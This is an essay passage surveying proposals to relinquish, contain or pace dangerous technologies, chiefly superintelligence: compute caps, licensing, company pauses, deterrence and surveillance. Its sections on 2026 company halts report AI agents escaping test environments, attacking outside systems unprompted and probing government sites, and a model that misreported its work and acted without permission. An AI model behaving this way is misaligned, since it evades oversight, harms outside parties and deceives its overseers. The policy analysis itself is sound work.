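Kurzweil's other example was a ban on replicators that carry the codes for their own replication. The ban would still allow what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle calls the broadcast architecture. A bacterium's DNA contains a complete set of plans for making another bacterium, and most early designs for self-replicating machines also stored their plans on board. Merkle's design keeps the plans in a central computer, which broadcasts instructions, for example as pulses of pressure, to many tiny constructors. Each constructor carries out a step when the signal arrives and stores no plans of its own, so it stops working if it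 drifts out of range.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) call the design "inherently safe" because the constructors cannot function alone. A constructor without a memory can also be smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch all the constructors to a new product by changing the broadcast.

Banning replicators that carry their own codes is relinquishment, but the broadcast architecture is containment by design. A factory using it would hold vast numbers of constructors, machines that copy themselves whenever a central computer sends the right signal. Withholding the plans from the constructors has one advantage over a wall, because a constructor that escapes still lacks them. But somebody has to guard the computer and make sure the constructors are never given a memory.

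Living cells show how such a barrier can fail. Freitas and Merkle point out that a cell uses a broadcast architecture internally. The nucleus sends out instructions as messenger RNA, and up to ten million ribosomes follow them to build proteins. A virus supplies its own instructions, and the ribosomes build parts for more viruses. Someone who could imitate the central computer might take over the constructors in the same way, which is why Jacobstein wanted the instructions encrypted.

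Kurzweil did not expect careful design to be enough. He also wanted regulators, computer-assisted surveillance and defenses that would work like an immune system. As evidence that such defenses can succeed, he cited computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He knew that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he argued that a lethal replicator would provoke a much stronger response. But that response would also have to be fast enough, because people could die before a vaccine was ready, whereas an engineer can send out a software fix within hours and restore a ruined computer from a backup.

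### Protection before danger

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, tries to solve this timing problem by changing the order in which technologies arrive. If anyone will be able to engineer a certain deadly virus ten years from now, but a vaccine against it is fifteen years away, people will be defenseless for five years. If governments could delay the virus by three years and speed up the vaccine by two, both would arrive in year thirteen.

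This approach can work even if Bostrom's completion conjecture is true and nobody can prevent a technology for good, because a prohibition that fails after three years has still provided the delay that was needed. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, applied similar reasoning to superintelligence in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes.

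The main objection is that it is often unclear which advances protect people. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, points to brain-computer interfaces, which some people hope will help humans keep up with a superintelligence but which might also give someone a new way to do harm. He also mentions researchers who were trying to control mouse populations with a contraceptive virus and accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far more lethal. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI models safer, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which drew more money into the race to build stronger ones.

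The objection is stronger for some technologies than for others. Better masks and air filters protect people from a pandemic and are of little use to anyone trying to start one. Advances that make people or machines more capable in general, including most advances in AI, are much harder to classify as protective or dangerous.

For some dangers, there may be no protective technology to speed up. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap and simple procedure that would let an ordinary person cause a global catastrophe. If such a recipe exists and no defense could stop it, he thinks the only safeguard is to suppress the research that leads to it. He finds it plausible that an easily made form of gray goo would be such a case. Differential development could then only delay the danger, and relinquishment would be the remaining option.

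### Aguirre's line for AI

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has worked out the most detailed version of narrow relinquishment for AI. He first argued for a limit on training compute in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), which he expanded into a full set of proposals in 2025. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out long or complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers never trained it for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

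Many useful systems have one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent, but neither is general. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from the combination of all three, which only humans have had until now. His rules are stricter for systems that have more of the properties.

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
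|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus controllability and a permanent off switch |
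| Above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aguirre describes his plan as a prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence, but only the compute caps are an outright ban. A developer could in principle get a license for a system that is strong in all three properties, but nobody can currently guarantee that such a system is safe, so the licensing requirement amounts to a prohibition for now. It would become ordinary regulation if researchers learned how to guarantee safety.

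The caps would start at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. Aguirre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the training cap is about 50 times higher. No system had reached it when he proposed it. He also limits running speed because recent models give better answers when they use more computation on each one. A model's training total includes the computation used to train any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Without that rule, a company could secretly train an enormous model and sell a small one that had learned its abilities.

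For systems with all three properties, Aguirre would also impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law already treats explosives this way. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies involved. Executives guilty of gross negligence would be personally liable and, in the worst cases, could go to prison. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault, by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small or safe. Courts could also order a halt to dangerous work.

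Aguirre favors liability partly because legislators could introduce it quickly. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. But liability deters a company from causing harm only if the company could pay for it and someone would be left to bring a lawsuit. A company that could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster has no more to lose from a $100 trillion one, and after human extinction there would be no lawsuits. Aguirre thinks liability is the wrong tool for large-scale risks in the long run and that regulation has to take over.

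He calls the systems that remain legal Tool AI. They include narrow systems with superhuman skills, general systems that advise but don't act, and combinations of systems whose work people can follow. He wants governments to fund research on secure chips and on mathematical proofs that software has certain properties, such as a working off switch. This combines a prohibition with differential technological development. He believes Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI, and points out that AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

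### Drawing the line in time

A narrow ban preserves more of a technology's benefits than a broad one, but it requires identifying the dangerous part before it does harm. Experts can get this wrong even when they know a technology well. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the American test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The bomb contained a form of lithium that the designers had assumed would play almost no part in the reaction, so they would have left it out of a rule against dangerous ingredients.

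Aguirre's line is harder to draw than the Foresight Institute's because the three properties are difficult to separate. He acknowledges that a large increase in one tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Programmers already turn language models into agents by adding software that lets them take actions. On a strict reading of his definition, any general model with expert-level skills may therefore count as autonomous too, and many of today's models would need a license they could not get. A looser reading would permit those models, but anyone with access to one might turn it into a forbidden system by adding software.

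Giving up self-replication in nanotechnology would also mean losing unusually little. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that medical nanorobots would be simpler and smaller if a factory made them than if they copied themselves inside the patient. Giving up self-replication would therefore improve the product. Autonomy in AI is different because customers will pay for a system that does a whole job without supervision. Aguirre describes current systems as limited in autonomy but says that companies are racing to change that. This year's escapes from test environments suggest that they are succeeding.

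The compute caps avoid arguments about what counts as autonomous, but they weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable AI systems, after five years a developer could match a system trained with 10^27 FLOP using about 10^25, half of what GPT-4 used. Regulators could lower the cap to keep up, but they would have to restrict more and more ordinary computing. Aguirre accepts that compute limits might not stay useful for long and hopes they would allow time to find something better.

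Yudkowsky and Soares want a general halt, which is far wider than Aguirre's proposal, because they argue that nobody can tell where the dangerous threshold lies. Their monitoring would begin at about eight top AI chips, while Aguirre's reporting rules begin at clusters of roughly a thousand similar chips, and his caps are far higher. Kurzweil's objection that a field consists of countless separate projects has less force against their proposal than it had against Joy's, since only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. His objection about lost benefits still applies, because a general halt would block stronger general-purpose assistants that might have been harmless and useful.

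Aguirre's reasons for stopping short of a general halt are partly political. He says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would bring all frontier AI development under a single international body, but he thinks it would take more political will than his own. He agrees with the prohibitionists that building a system first and checking its safety afterward is dangerous, because its owners would be under enormous pressure to use it and others would try to steal it. They still disagree about how far today's systems are from the threshold. His caps would preserve most of the benefits of AI at a modest risk if a system trained with 10^27 FLOP is still too weak to overpower people, but they would permit the disaster they are meant to prevent if it is strong enough. Aguirre offers the figure only as a starting point, which might be raised or lowered with a better understanding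 of how capability grows with computation.

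## The case for building superintelligence within limits

Aguirre would prohibit AI systems above a fixed limit, while the heads of the leading AI companies would keep building and slow down whenever safety work falls behind. They accept much of what the prohibitionists say about the danger, but they expect others to build superintelligence even if careful developers stop. They also think researchers learn to control powerful systems mainly by working on them.

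### Suleyman's version of containment

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he used "containment" to mean the ability to control a technology, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down at any stage. This is broader than putting barriers around a laboratory, and it leaves relinquishment as an option.

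He proposed ten kinds of measures. Companies at the frontier would spend at least a fifth of their research budgets on safety, and outsiders would audit their systems. Governments would license the most powerful systems and slow development through controls on the few firms that make advanced chips. Companies would adopt legal structures that weigh public benefit against profit, and states would sign treaties. The measures depend on one another. An auditor can check only what researchers know how to test, and a licensing rule does little if a company can move to a country without one.

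Overlapping safeguards protect people far better than a single one, provided they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a company racing its competitors may cut its safety budget, hurry its auditors and lobby against licensing all at once, and then the chance that all three fail is much closer to one in ten. Suleyman experienced this kind of pressure after Google bought DeepMind, when he and his co-founders spent years trying and failing to secure independent oversight for it.

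He admitted that containment has rarely worked. Ottoman rulers restricted printing and the Luddites smashed textile machines, but useful technologies kept getting cheaper and spreading. Nuclear weapons were his main exception, and only a partial one, because several more states acquired them despite their cost and the terror they inspire. He expected AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain because they improve quickly, have many uses, and can give a small group enormous power.

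He still preferred containment to prohibition. He argued that aging societies need new technology to maintain their living standards, so a general halt would end in decline, and that enforcing one might require a surveillance state. But the history he described is as much evidence against containment as against prohibition, because both failed under pressure from demand and rivalry. He made a stronger case that containment is necessary than that it is possible, much as Joy had for relinquishment.

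Suleyman has since set out to build superintelligence himself, leading a team that Microsoft formed in November 2025. In an essay that month, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer about how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He therefore wanted systems "within limits", mostly specialized and with little autonomy. One of his examples was medical diagnosis, where a Microsoft system had solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases. Doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20 percent. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. His plan resembles Aguirre's Tool AI, except that Suleyman relies on Microsoft to respect the limits, while Aguirre wants them set by law.

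### Pacing

In 2026, developers call their position "pacing", after *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked for a workable way to slow or stop AI development but left open when anyone should use it.

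In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

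Amodei said he saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability. This is a serious argument against stopping too early, but it assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

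Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need an exemption from antitrust law, since rivals who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared that limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought it was barely achievable.

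He turned the plan into legislative proposals on November 30. They would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop a more powerful one, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. A waiting period limits how often models can help build their successors, but not how much each successor improves.

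Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei never explained why he thought safe development possible, or why he expected to notice if it were not. He also wanted Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. That is a fair request, because a universal pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave only the other two reasons.

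### OpenAI's safety cases and capability limits

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

A colleague would write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody responded to a high-priority alarm in time, training would stop automatically. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI was already applying these rules internally.

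OpenAI employees hold all the vetoes, and the guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a system that shares its developers' aims could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety techniques improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*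 (2026) reported that the proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a limit, unless regulators also used other tests. Aguirre's compute caps have a similar weakness, since better methods can produce more capable models with the same computation.

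### What the companies actually stopped

OpenAI halted some of its work several times in 2026 after its agents escaped from test environments. Anthropic announced a longer delay in November, which Amodei called a precaution and not a response to any incident.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Varied from job to job | A more restricted way to run code, and a review of each job |
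| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened test environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended | Confidence in additional safeguards |
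| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |

*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) described the summer halts, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the August 28 date. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported the condition for ending the September pause. Alignment here means getting a model to act as people intend. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

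The restrictions took computation, staff and time. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covered. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thought six weeks mattered in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

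OpenAI also canceled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the company planned to train the same underlying model further, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. By November 19, less than two months later, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* mentions alongside new models from Anthropic and Google.

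OpenAI and Anthropic paused particular stages of work, in most cases for weeks, so that they could continue trying to build superintelligence with better containment. These pauses were short moratoria, not relinquishment, which would have meant giving up the attempt. They also left the decision to resume with the company that wanted to resume. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, development would instead wait for a scientific consensus and public support.

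Outsiders cannot easily check such a halt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin in January. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is some evidence that the delay is real, but it doesn't show whether the company used the time well.

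### Why competitors might not hold back

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the main weakness of voluntary restraint in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

Suppose two companies each gain 3 units a month when both hold back and 1 when both race. A company that races alone gains 5, and its rival gets nothing. In a single month, racing always pays more. Over many months, though, a company that cheats collects 5 only until its rival notices and starts racing too, and after that it collects 1. If neither ever trusts the other again, holding back pays as long as

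δ^*k* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Here *k* is the number of months before the rival notices, and δ is the value a company puts on next month's gains relative to this month's. If the rival notices after one month, δ has to be at least 0.5. If the rival takes six months, δ has to be at least 0.89, so only a patient company would keep the agreement.

This is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, since they would shorten the time that cheating goes unnoticed. But Zvi reported that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The calculation also assumes there will be later months in which to punish a cheat. If a company could use self-improving AI to gain a permanent lead within weeks, the threat of future racing would not deter it.

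Amodei responds to competitive pressure with what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates accept an offer from Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and the other toward superintelligence.

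A company or country that is well ahead can also slow down alone without falling behind. mtslive argued in *America First* that only the United States can produce a frontier model, so the country might pace AI progress without waiting for China. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was ahead, but that may not have been restraint under pressure. Altman said the model would not have been good for users, and a company can have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold a bad product.

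A law that bound every company would remove most of the advantage of cheating, at least within one country. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Toda Peace Institute argued that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for a danger this large and called for a United Nations process on verification. Since then, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

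### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on fear instead of trust. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now at Meta. They thought a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work.

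Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states can already stop one another from building superintelligence. If one country seems close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the rest, or that might escape its control, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert tampering, then launch open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. A government that expects this has little to gain from rushing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They wanted governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and to build data centers away from cities.

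Deterrence would restrain rival states but not terrorists, so they also proposed non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips and help prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also wanted countries to compete, for example by making AI chips at home so that an invasion of Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

The main criticism is that a state may not be able to tell when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A rival can count data centers by satellite, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. A state that misses or misreads the warning signs could act too late or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfectly clear thresholds. Large AI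 projects also employ many people and use ordinary communications, which gives spies a good chance of learning about them.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state has to use force. A nuclear state can wait for an attack and then retaliate, because its submarines will survive, but under MAIM a state has to strike before its rival succeeds and may lose the chance if it waits. That makes false alarms more dangerous, particularly between nuclear powers. Still, a treaty would face some of the same difficulty, since somebody has to detect a violation and decide how to respond. Miotti, who wants a complete ban, would also back it with deterrence.

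### Wang's doubts about control

In November 2026 Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of the most extreme forms of superintelligence, such as a system that improves itself without constraint or one 1,000 times smarter than people in every field, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He also called it "lazy thinking" for the industry to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

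Meta's Alexandr Wang believed that AI could give everyone more power over their own lives if the whole industry left its "default path", but he wasn't calling for a halt. In a second post, he defended Meta's record. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quoted him as saying that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to devote most of its computing power to customers rather than to self-improvement.

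Wang's doubts weaken one of the usual reasons for building within limits. If superintelligence is not inevitable, a developer cannot justify building it just because somebody else will. Wang's doubts also imply that some systems should remain unbuilt unless people find a way to control them. Altman and Brockman's limits imply the same, since a company that could never prove its safeguards adequate could never cross the next limit. In that case, their position becomes narrow relinquishment, and they differ from Aguirre only on where the line should be and who has the power to move it.

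## The case that relinquishment fails or does harm

Suleyman and Amodei oppose a general halt, but both have said that their companies would stop building a system they could not control. Max More wanted technology to advance faster. He led the Extropy Institute, which promoted technology as a way to overcome aging and other human limits. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called Joy's proposal unworkable and "ethically appalling". He accepted relinquishment only when it was narrow and voluntary and a safer method was available.

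Max More and later critics argue that a prohibition would be futile, would leave dangerous work to the least scrupulous, would require a tyranny to enforce, and would deprive people of protection against other threats.

### Futility and the completion conjecture

More thought that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that could bring them enormous benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect.

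The technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) is a more general version of this objection. It holds that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". Bostrom reasoned that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Researchers may reach the same capability by another route, or the original route may become so easy that very little effort is enough.

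The conjecture does not predict when a capability will arrive. *Differential Technology Development* mentions the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, though it could probably have been built in Babbage's lifetime. The capability did arrive, as the conjecture predicts, but about 170 years after Babbage conceived it. The conjecture also does not imply that anyone will use a capability once it exists.

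Bostrom's technological completion conjecture may be false. He noted that it would fail if some capability were too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people never developed a possible technology even though research continued. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't prove that such a ban must fail, because it assumes that none will succeed. The evidence against a permanent ban is the historical record and the falling cost of doing what earlier generations found hard.

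Even if the conjecture is true, a delay can give people time to develop protective technologies first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom adds that society may become better at handling dangerous inventions in the meantime. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after ocean crossings. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. But delay helps only if people use the time, and Bostrom concedes that it is not a lasting solution if no good defense against a technology will ever exist.

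### Leaving the work to the least scrupulous

A ban might also change who does the research. Kurzweil warned that if governments abandoned whole fields, terrorists and other irresponsible people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". Max More thought that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave powerful technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to speed up their research so they could defend themselves.

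A ban is likely to stop a scientist, who needs funding, an employer and a good reputation, but less likely to stop a criminal, who is already breaking the law. Economists call this kind of effect adverse selection. Sandberg points out that decades of drug prohibition sharply reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, while criminals kept inventing new drugs and better ways to make old ones.

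But enriching uranium, unlike making drugs, can't be done in a small hidden laboratory. Sandberg concludes from past bans that a ban can work when a technology requires large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved. Kurzweil's warning is convincing for the pathogens he had in mind, which any college biology laboratory could make.

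Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models, and their data centers are hard to hide, so a terrorist group could not take over the field after a ban. But demand for AI is enormous, and many companies and governments are involved, which makes a ban harder to maintain. The most likely violator is a state or a company that a state protects, so More's objection depends on whether other countries would notice the violation in time to stop it. As better methods reduce the computation needed, smaller groups will also be able to break the ban.

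The objection also assumes that a careful developer would do much better than a reckless one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone no matter who builds it, so driving out the careful developers would not make the outcome worse. It would be a serious loss if careful developers have a good chance of success. Even then, a ban would slow the reckless ones, because they would have fewer published results to copy and would have to recruit in secret.

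### The urn of inventions

More wrote that coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". He mentioned book burning and state control of science but left the full argument for another essay. Bostrom later examined in detail how much policing a dangerous technology might require.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

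To illustrate a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In his scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants to keep it secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. Even if the government closed every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently.

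Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

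The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime that almost everyone condemns. States have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict. Human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

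Bostrom considers the Vulnerable World Hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to produce a capability that makes the devastation of civilization likely, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Much of the dispute about enforcement depends on which hypothesis is closer to the truth, because in a friendly world a global system of control would restrict everyone's freedom and prevent almost nothing.

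### Bostrom on relinquishment

Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". Invention would have to stop almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. One of his examples is laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but could also make bomb material easier to produce in a small plant.

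A ban on superintelligence is limited relinquishment in this sense, so his judgment of general relinquishment does not count against it. But he thinks limited relinquishment protects only against dangers people can foresee. For other dangers, he looks to policing and global governance, and how much of each is needed depends on what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would prevent disaster |
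|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Powerful states have reasons to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals that one side could wipe out by striking first | Global governance |
| Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance, in some cases with closer policing |
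| A technology has a danger nobody knows about | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment, though neither is reliable |

Watching everyone is clearly necessary only if people can make weapons of mass destruction at home. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment would not deter them, and if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, nobody can keep them out of reach. The police would have to catch these people while they were preparing an attack, which means monitoring the whole population because nobody knows who they are.

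Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software flags suspicious behavior, and an officer who sees the footage can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He also expects that after homemade bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

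He does not recommend such a system all things considered. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let people try anything better. But he notes that the system would take years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning. So a government that wanted to be ready would have to build it in advance and trust its successors not to misuse it.

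### Control at the source

Advocates of relinquishment can use Bostrom's analysis to answer More. The freedom tags are needed because people already know how to make the weapon. If nobody had developed the technology, there would be no such knowledge to police. Stopping a few laboratories early may therefore require much less coercion than watching billions of people later. Bostrom similarly suggests that in synthetic biology, a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine.

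The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that it makes more sense to direct technological development than to wait for dangerous inventions and then police their use. He proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can identify the dangerous ones and avoid inventing them. In the same way, a mechanic with a rough mental map of a car can usually find which of its thousands of parts has failed, even when the owner may have no idea.

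Such a map would also help anyone looking for a black ball. Nielsen observes that knowing a dangerous thing is possible can be almost enough to bring it about. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people who wanted power to found what became the leading AI companies. The map would therefore have to be partly secret, and a government that restricts research on secret grounds is hard to hold to account.

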